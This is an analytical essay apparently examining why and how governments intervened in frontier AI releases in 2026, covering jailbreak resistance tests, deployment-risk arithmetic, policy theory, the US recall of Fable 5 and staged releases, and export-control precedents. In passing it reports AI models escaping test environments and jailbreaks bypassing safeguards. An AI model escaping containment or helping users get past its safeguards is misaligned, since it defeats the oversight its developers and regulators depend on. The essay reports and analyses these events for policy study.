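The obvious doubt about the first premise is that capability tests do not measure harm, since a poisoner, for example, needs materials and practical skill as well as good answers. Hersman cites a benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but she adds that it measures knowledge, not weaponisation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute on models released up to October 2025, similarly warns that its results are not a forecast.

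This objection is much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. In a cyber test, a model has to find a flaw in software and exploit it, which is also what an attacker does, so little separates passing the test from causing harm. In a biology test, the model gives a written answer, and causing an outbreak would take a great deal of laboratory work beyond that. The premise still holds in biology because it is only that the capability could cause grave harm, but a sceptical official can more easily justify waiting. The objection does not apply to models failing at the work they are deployed to do, because such failures do not depend on unusual capability.

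Some safeguards have improved quickly, which is the best reason to doubt that safeguards will stay easy to bypass. UK AISI attacked the protections against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak. On the later one, the same result took more than seven hours and a new method, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer. Anthropic reports that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. If attacks keep getting harder like this, few people will be able to carry them out.

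An attacker can choose which model to attack. By the time of its report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and simple, widely available tricks worked on some recent models. When the institute compared models' capability with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Resistance depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into defences. The cost of building a model with any given capability falls over time, so poorly guarded models will eventually match the capability of a well-guarded one.

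Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to develop, watch for the ones that got through, and keep customers' data for thirty days to investigate them. This kind of strategy leaves some risk by design, because some jailbreaks are expected to succeed.

UK AISI makes a modest case for safeguards, arguing that they give people time to prepare. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it cheaply. During that period, defenders can repair systems and legislators can write rules. This is a good reason to build safeguards, but also a reason to intervene, because a government that values the buffer can lengthen it by delaying a release. The unnamed official who wanted Fable 5 "locked down" until the government had hardened its own systems seems to have reasoned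 this way.

### What wider deployment does to the odds

More deployment does not always mean more harm. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in the 1970s, yet fewer people die in crashes. Use exposes faults, engineers fix them, and the next version is safer. Deploying AI can also protect people directly, as when defenders use a model to repair software before anyone attacks it.

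How safe each deployment needs to be depends on how many there are. Suppose that each deployment of a model in a high-stakes setting has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious event, and that deployments fail independently of one another. (The 0.1% figure is invented; nobody knows the real one.) Each deployment then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a serious event. The chance that all *n* deployments do so is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one serious event that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

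| Deployments | Yearly risk of each | Chance of at least one event in a year | Average number of events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 1 |

If each deployment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious event each year, such an event is unlikely in any one year with 100 deployments but more likely than not with 1,000. Halving the risk of each deployment still leaves a 39% chance with 1,000. If deployment grows tenfold, developers have to cut the risk of each deployment about tenfold to keep the overall risk the same. Airlines reduced the risk per flight faster than flights increased, but this took decades, under regulators who could ground aircraft. Aviation therefore shows that growth can be compatible with safety, but it is poor evidence that safety can be achieved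 without intervention.

The table's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. A thousand hospitals that use the same model share its flaws. In the extreme case, the only danger is a single flaw in the shared model, with a 0.1% chance per year of making all thousand deployments fail on the same day. Each hospital faces the same risk as before, and the average number of failures is still one a year, but the chance of any failure in a given year drops from 63% to 0.1%.

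Real deployments would lie between these extremes. If half of each hospital's risk came from local causes, such as a careless installation, and half from the shared flaw, the yearly chance of at least one event would be about 39%. Nearly all of that chance would come from isolated accidents, and the chance of the thousandfold failure would be 0.05%. A government watching such a system would see small incidents and could easily conclude from them that it understood the risk.

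In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the technology chief of the IT company Advania UK counts four frontier models that broke out of isolated test environments in the summer of 2026. He traces three of the cases to one outside evaluator that repeated the same kind of configuration mistake. He adds that once one company had disclosed an escape, others had reason to disclose theirs quickly. Politicians saw a cluster of incidents partly because three of them shared a cause and partly because the companies chose to disclose them at about the same time.

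Misuse can cluster in the same way, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, making it available to every user of the model.

The cause of accidents affects what a government is likely to do. If accidents come from local carelessness, withdrawing the model harms everyone who installed it properly. If they come from a flaw in the shared model, a single order to the developer removes the danger everywhere. That makes a recall more effective and more tempting, though it also takes the model away from every legitimate user at once.

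### Who gets the blame

People do not automatically blame the government for what a product does. If an AI agent empties a customer's account, the customer will blame the bank, and the bank will blame the developer. After a cyberattack, people may blame the attacker. This objection is probably right for small harms, and deployment can multiply such harms for years without drawing a minister's attention.

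Harms to national security are different because protecting the country is the government's own job. Officials are also easier to blame once they have tested and approved a model, as they reportedly had with Fable 5. By the time they learned of Amazon's finding, they could not disclaim responsibility for the model, and any later attack using it would have been partly their failure. No official has given this as a motive, so it is an inference. If it is correct, voluntary testing gives officials a personal reason to intervene, even though it looks like a mild alternative to intervention.

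Evidence about public opinion is thinner. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to AI Central, the bill's sponsors say 86% of voters support a guaranteed shutdown capability. That figure comes from people promoting a bill, and voters give up nothing by supporting an off switch. It would be stronger evidence if the question had mentioned losing a tool they use at work.

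### How political scientists explain sudden regulation

Governments rarely add regulation at a steady pace, even though the argument so far suggests that pressure to intervene should rise steadily as deployment widens. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain this uneven pace.

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon argued that three things have to come together for policy to change: a problem that officials are paying attention to, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a political situation that gives someone in power a motive to adopt it. He called these the problem, policy and politics streams because each develops mostly independently. When they meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and most windows close before anyone has used them. A guide for campaigners in the Commons Library therefore advises advocates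 to have their preferred proposal ready before a window opens.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey research based on Kingdon's framework, explain that it is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The dispute over Fable 5 fits that description fairly well. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. A defender would call that routine maintenance, while an official worried about Chinese hackers would see a list of flaws to exploit.

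Kingdon thought that a problem usually needs a push before officials notice it, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol, or something in a policymaker's own experience. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland refined the idea of the disaster by studying the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. That timing leaves officials and industry no chance to settle the matter quietly. Groups that already wanted change can point to the event as proof that existing policy has failed.

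Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original notion of a focusing event was too broad. Even events that fit a narrower definition do not reliably produce new policy. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their best-known book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) set out to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and car safety. They found that policy on such issues tends to stay much the same for long periods and then change a great deal in a short burst. They write that Americans were convinced in 1955 that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, and two decades later were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

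Baumgartner and Jones begin their explanation with what they call a policy monopoly, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. A new technology's makers and friendly officials build this arrangement while the public is enthusiastic, and it can protect an industry for decades. Critics break it by changing the technology's image and by taking their case to another institution, such as a different congressional committee or a court. In a separate article on civilian nuclear policy, Baumgartner and Jones traced how these two changes reinforce each other. A new image helps critics get a hearing in a new institution, and that institution's attention spreads the image further.

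A later account of the theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* adds that decision-makers cannot attend to everything at once, so most issues stay with specialists who make small adjustments. When an issue finally reaches the top of the agenda, the correction can be large because leaders have neglected it for years.

### How well the theories fit June 2026

On the available evidence, nobody had been harmed by Fable 5 when Lutnick sent his letter. Birkland's definition fits only in part. Amazon's demonstration may have revealed the possibility of greater harm, but it reached officials privately, and the public heard of it only after the government had acted. It therefore could not have led anyone outside the government to demand the order.

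Kingdon's broader idea of a push fits much better, because a problem, a proposal and a motive had all come together by 12 June. Bessent was already dealing with the banks' plans to use Mythos when Amazon brought him its warning. The "is informed" letter was available as a ready-made instrument. The political situation also favoured intervention. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that relations between the administration and Anthropic had ruptured earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

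This fit is weak evidence for Kingdon's framework, which is loose enough to accommodate almost any decision after the fact. Using it in May to predict the order would have been much harder. But the case does show that a demonstration can be enough to prompt intervention, as it was in June, contrary to the common assumption that governments will leave AI alone until something terrible happens.

The theory of long stability and short bursts is harder to judge. Before June, the developers decided when to release their models and a small technical agency tested them by agreement, which looks something like a policy monopoly. Then both the image and the institution changed. Anthropic itself had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for the public, and the decision passed from government testers to the commerce secretary. But the earlier arrangement had lasted only a few years and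 the order only eighteen days, while Baumgartner and Jones were interested in bursts that shape policy for decades. If June was such a burst, the evidence will be in what outlasted the order, such as Anthropic's promises of early access and the August testing framework.

Perceptions of AI kept changing over the summer. After the July escapes, Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* called for governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology. Daalder is a former US ambassador to NATO who had spent much of his career on weapons and arms control. When people with his background take up AI, the issue is no longer confined to the technologists who used to handle it.

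The July escape was much closer than the June demonstration to Birkland's kind of event, because it was sudden and public and did real damage to another company. It was followed within two days by a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the largest developers to slow, suspend or shut down a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusal. So far the bill has only added pressure, whereas the private demonstration in June led to a binding order.

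The difference is most likely due to who had to agree. A commerce secretary who already has the power needs to convince only himself and perhaps a few colleagues, and a demonstration in a meeting room can do that. To create a new power, sponsors must persuade hundreds of legislators, who respond to things their voters have heard about. There is therefore less need for a dramatic public event when an official can already act alone.

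Whether a danger can be demonstrated safely also matters. A researcher can show an official a software flaw on a laptop in a few minutes without hurting anybody, but nobody can safely demonstrate an epidemic. Hersman writes that a biological counterpart to the Mythos alarm would look different, because cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable while demonstrable cases of biological misuse are rare. She expects a period of high anxiety and little shared information, in which officials could as easily overreact as miss the danger.

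### Users who resist

Deployment also creates opponents of intervention. Within two days of the June order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift it. The signatories work to prevent the attacks that worried the government. A customer sued, and four members of Congress warned of harm to whole sectors. In objecting to the recall, Anthropic cited the product's hundreds of millions of users. If every new user is someone who could object, opposition to intervention might grow as fast as the pressure to intervene.

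This is the most serious objection to the argument's conclusion, and the events of June do not settle it. The users did not prevent the order. They may have helped end it, but the reasons Lutnick gave were safeguards and promises, and Anthropic was negotiating throughout.

Baumgartner and Jones's history gives some support to both sides. The nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries had rich defenders and friendly officials, and they held out for decades, but all of them eventually lost ground. Baumgartner and Jones also planned a chapter on issues such as drug abuse and child abuse, which have no politically legitimate defenders and where governments argue only over how to fight them. Misuse of AI to make a weapon is similar, since nobody will campaign for a right to instructions for nerve gas. General-purpose models do have legitimate defenders, because an order that stops a poisoner from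 using one also stops a pharmacist. A measure will therefore have fewer opponents if it targets harmful use more precisely.

Resistance from users is therefore more likely to change the form of intervention than to prevent it. Officials who want to avoid this resistance have a reason to act before a model has many users, because customers miss a model less if they have never had it. They restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners for only twelve days after its launch. Officials can also restrict particular functions, or exempt trusted organisations, as Lutnick did on 26 June.

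As dependence on AI grows, abruptly recalling a model may eventually become dangerous itself. UK AISI reports that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. If a hospital or power grid cannot work safely without a model, switching it off could cause the kind of harm the recall was meant to prevent, and the public would have good reason to blame the government. Governments may therefore become less willing to withdraw a model overnight in such settings, even as pressure to intervene keeps rising.

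### Five questions for any field

How strongly the argument applies to a field depends on the answers to five questions. Adding up the answers does not work, because a bad answer to one question may cancel good answers to the rest. For example, even a severe danger produces little useful intervention if there is nothing officials can control.

1. How severe is the worst case? A possible mass killing can create pressure even if it is very unlikely, whereas a steady series of small accidents usually goes to courts and insurers. The answer should take account of shared models, which can turn many small failures into one large one.

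2. Has there been a visible event? A public disaster helps advocates to win new laws, but June showed that officials with existing powers may need only a convincing demonstration. So it is worth asking whether anyone could give one.

3. Does a control point exist? A control point is a step that a harmful project must pass through and that a government can supervise, such as ordering synthetic DNA. A hosted model can itself be one, as Fable 5 was. If a better control point lies elsewhere, a government may reasonably leave the model alone.

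4. Does legal power exist? It matters who holds the power and how quickly they can use it, as well as whether it appears in a statute. An official who can act by letter will probably move sooner than one who has to wait for a legislature.

5. What would intervention cost legitimate users? The cost depends on how many people rely on the model, whether they have a substitute, and how well a measure can separate them from the people it is aimed at. Where the cost is high, officials are more likely to choose a narrow rule or an early one.

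## Cybersecurity: the area where intervention came first

When the US government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it was worried each time about the model's ability to find flaws in software. Defenders need that ability as much as attackers do, so it is hard to write a rule that keeps a model from attackers but leaves it available to defenders.

### Why repair and attack need the same help

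A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner never intended, such as reading other customers' records. A defender has to find the mistake, confirm that it is real, write and test a correction (a patch), and get users to install it. An attacker has to do the first two steps as well before using the mistake to break in. Defenders and attackers also both write exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a mistake, because that is the surest way to confirm that the mistake matters. A careful defender runs the exploit again after writing the patch to check that the patch stops it.

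A rule on access could depend on what people ask for, but defenders and attackers ask for much the same thing. It could depend on whether people own the code. That works for a bank checking its own systems, but not for open-source software, which anyone may read and which runs much of the internet. Or it could require checks on people's identity and purpose. Large companies with security departments pass such checks easily, but a volunteer in Brazil who maintains a small, widely used program in the evenings may not, and the flaws in her program are just as useful to an attacker.

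Developers usually combine checks on requests with checks on identity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of how well request checks work. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model from September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expected the new safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some not obviously related to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT may ask a user to review a flagged action, but customers who connect their own software to the model will find that the task stops.

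### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before comparable models became common. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's reasoning the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

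Six weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's comparison is the most informative because the same organisation used both the older and newer models on the same product, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

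Anthropic has an obvious interest in these figures, but its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects allows a partial check because outsiders reviewed a sample of the results. The model rated 6,202 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. More than a third were therefore either less severe than the model had estimated or not flaws at all. If the sample is typical, the full set still contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

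### A simulated attack on a company network

After finding a flaw, an intruder usually still has to move from one machine to the next, collecting permissions on the way. To test whether AI models can do this, UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

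The test was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

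Those limits did not last long. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, matching the first version of Mythos Preview.

The institute also tracks shorter tasks, measuring each by how long it takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could do at that reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but the institute could not measure well by how much, because they solved almost all of its longest tasks. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

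### OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

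Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts also tested it on a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. It found unknown vulnerabilities in both and built working exploits from them.

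These targets were much harder than UK AISI's simulated network, so the results are more worrying. But OpenAI chose and graded the tests, and a hardened program in a test is still easier to attack than a network with a security team watching it.

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, with defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. It presented this as its own decision under its own framework, so on the public record it is not a government intervention. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that the company announced a separate model in November for finding and patching vulnerabilities. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model went first to a limited number of customers and had helped to find 948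 potential problems in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per potential problem, which well-funded attackers could easily afford if they had the model.

### A senator's claim about classified systems

On 11 June, the day before the export order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The claim remains unconfirmed. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story, reports that the NSA declined to comment.

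Warner described break-ins, but an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a weaker account. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* made the quotation famous, later warned readers not to take it literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose the most striking version. The official's account is safer to rely on. If it is right, officials knew in June that their most sensitive networks needed repairs, which would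 explain why they wanted time.

### What the government has done since April

The government's first known objection came at the end of April, six weeks before the export order, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names the NSA among the existing users. The government was therefore acting partly as a customer protecting its own access. It also had a security reason to hesitate, because a few unauthorised people had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and every new organisation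 with access is another possible way in.

The objection delayed the expansion by about a month. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government beforehand.

Soon after the June order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Access began with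 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one at a time.

The request divided the president's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting the best American models departs from the strategy the president set a year earlier.

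CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source called this a green light, but a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official is right about the law, but Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that customers needed government clearance before they could use the model, and in practice they did for two weeks.

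The August testing framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with allied governments.

Since then, the government's public actions have dealt with reporting and repair. On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

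A more serious matter came up on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that several AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now used to keep messages and payments secret. The NSA and two other agencies did not name the affected systems and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

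The agencies responded by pressing for faster repairs. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption and, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports, to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* explains that the administration wants to harden systems before these capabilities spread, including to criminals and foreign adversaries. None of these published measures limits who may use a model. In June, by contrast, officials restricted the model within hours of hearing about a much smaller finding. In December the developers had brought the problem to the government themselves, and a replacement for the weak encryption was already available.

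### Did the June order hurt defenders?

Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic privately showed her the paper behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the prompts that worked were ordinary defensive requests to repair code and test the repair. She says Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse for defenders.

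Anthropic later introduced a new classifier that blocks the technique, so her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong. But Fable 5 now also refuses harmless coding requests more often, as she predicted.

*On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, which organises public tests of AI security, objects, as Anthropic does, to the standard behind the recall. It adds that many open-source developers are not US citizens. These developers lost access to the two models when attackers were exploiting newly reported flaws increasingly quickly. The order also shut out UK AISI, according to Straight Arrow, though few bodies are better placed to advise a government on how dangerous a model is.

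The open letter against the order, which eventually had more than 100 signatories, said that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not "uniquely good". If attackers can do the same with other tools, the restriction hinders only defenders.

### The case for buying time

No official has made the opposing case in full, but it amounts to an argument for lengthening UK AISI's adaptation buffer until defenders have fixed their software.

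Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the repairs will probably take months. By 22 May it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Even if all 75 patches came after the April announcement, the remaining 455 would take about nine months at that pace, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. The pace should improve, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many patches arrive late in that period. But some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Users then have to install each patch, and many are slow to do so.

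Whether a delay helps depends on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short. GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on UK AISI's simulated attack by May, and officials were calling GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like" by 25 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. A lasting restriction on Anthropic alone would soon have lost most of its value, which may be why officials asked OpenAI to wait as well.

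But OpenAI also guards its models, so criminals did not gain the capability when it caught up. An open-weight model at the level of Mythos would matter more, because its users could remove any safeguards. In June Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to reach that level "within months". Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Both forecasters have a stake in the argument. If they are roughly right, defenders have between a few months and a year. The repairs seem to need about that long, so a delay of that length would be worth having.

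This supports staged releases much better than it supports the order of 12 June. Time helps defenders only if they can use the model while attackers cannot. Project Glasswing was designed to do this, and so to some extent was the limited release of GPT-5.6. The June order took the new models away from defenders too. It lasted eighteen days, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, so the order allowed time for little more than one round of repairs. Anthropic's tests suggest that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could already find the flaws found through this particular jailbreak, so restricting Fable 5 gave defenders no extra time against that danger. Officials could reasonably answer that they feared what the next jailbreak would unlock, but they gave no evidence for that fear.

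### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Moussouris joked that she wanted to print T-shirts calling "fix this code" a munition. In the 1990s, when US law treated encryption code as a munition, protesters wore shirts printed with a few lines of it.

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the same rules as weapons, largely because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. It readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one by trial and error in about eight days. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and sold a 40-bit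 version abroad. Many Americans also got the 40-bit version because it was easier to obtain.

The controls became harder to defend as strong encryption spread despite them. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the strong encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Foreign companies could sell products that American ones could not, and online shops and banks needed good encryption to operate. A federal court also ruled that source code was speech under the Constitution. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more permissive list. In January 2000, the department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

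The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for years, which gave the intelligence agencies some of what they wanted. They also left a weakness behind, because many websites went on supporting the old export-grade keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use those keys, including connections made by Americans.

The June order differs from the encryption controls in two respects, though its critics see the same mistake in both. No government could get PGP back once it was on the internet, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off. Encryption also mainly protects its user, while a model that finds flaws can directly help its user attack someone else. The US government therefore has more control over a hosted model than it had over encryption, and a better reason to use that control. An equally capable open-weight model could not be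 recalled after release, but it could still help its user attack others.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each country applies it through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added tools for creating, running or delivering "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's protections to extract data or take control. Their main concern was companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

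According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability reports and help for victims of an attack. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send a German company the technical details of a flaw in its own product, and attackers could have exploited the flaw in the meantime. When BIS proposed an American version of the rule in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that it withdrew the draft. Moussouris served on the expert group that spent years renegotiating the text. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and in 2021 BIS issued its own rule with further exceptions.

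This precedent is closer to the Fable case than encryption is, because it concerned the same work and harmed the same people. It also shows that governments can correct such a rule when they listen to the people who do the work. But the exemption relies on a person who knows why she is sharing information and can be held accountable for it later. A model usually receives only the text of a request, and an attacker can claim to be a defender. An exemption for defensive use of AI would therefore have to depend on vetting users, as Glasswing does.

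The controls also differed in scope and timing. Wassenaar covered specialised tools from a fairly small number of sellers, whereas most users of Fable 5 had nothing to do with security. An "is informed" letter takes effect the day it arrives, but the United States took almost eight years to turn the Wassenaar agreement into a rule, which gave experts time to find its faults before anyone in America had to obey it.

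### The five questions for cybersecurity

**Severity.** Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. "Affect" could mean a day without email or a week without electricity, so the figure is a poor guide to deaths. Shared software makes very large events possible. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it. Huge financial losses are easier to imagine than mass death, though an attack on hospitals or water systems could kill people.

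The American interventions did not follow any publicly known disaster caused by a criminal using a frontier model. Since the summer, break-ins by the developers' own AI agents have added public pressure.

A hosted model is a good control point because the developer can check identities, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements. R&D World reported in early June that cheap open-weight models still fell below the level of cyber skill that worried Washington. By November, according to The Vanguard USA, some researchers were complaining that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The vulnerable software is a second control point, and will remain one when capable models are widely available. Repairing it is slower than restricting access to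 a hosted model and involves thousands of organisations.

The US government has used both an export letter and an informal request to intervene. Each worked within hours or days, even though the letter's legal basis was doubtful.

The main restraint on intervention is the harm it does to legitimate users. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and a list of 20 or even 200 approved customers would exclude nearly all of them.

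Further intervention in cybersecurity is very likely, since officials have the means and need little persuading. They will probably favour early access for vetted defenders over another recall, because it burdens legitimate users less and makes better use of the time gained. Once an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos, limits on older hosted models will protect very little, and governments will have to rely on fixing software vulnerabilities.

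## Biosecurity: controls on models and controls on synthetic DNA

Even with a model's help, someone who wants to cause an outbreak has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. Governments can therefore control models or the supply of materials. The US government's known restrictions on models have all concerned cyber capability. Its main new measure against engineered diseases, issued in November 2026, governs purchases of synthetic DNA.

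### Language models and design tools

General language models such as Claude and GPT can explain a published method in plain language, suggest why an experiment failed and help a beginner decide what to try next. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins, genes or whole genomes. Their output is of little use to someone who cannot judge or build it, so they mostly help trained scientists.

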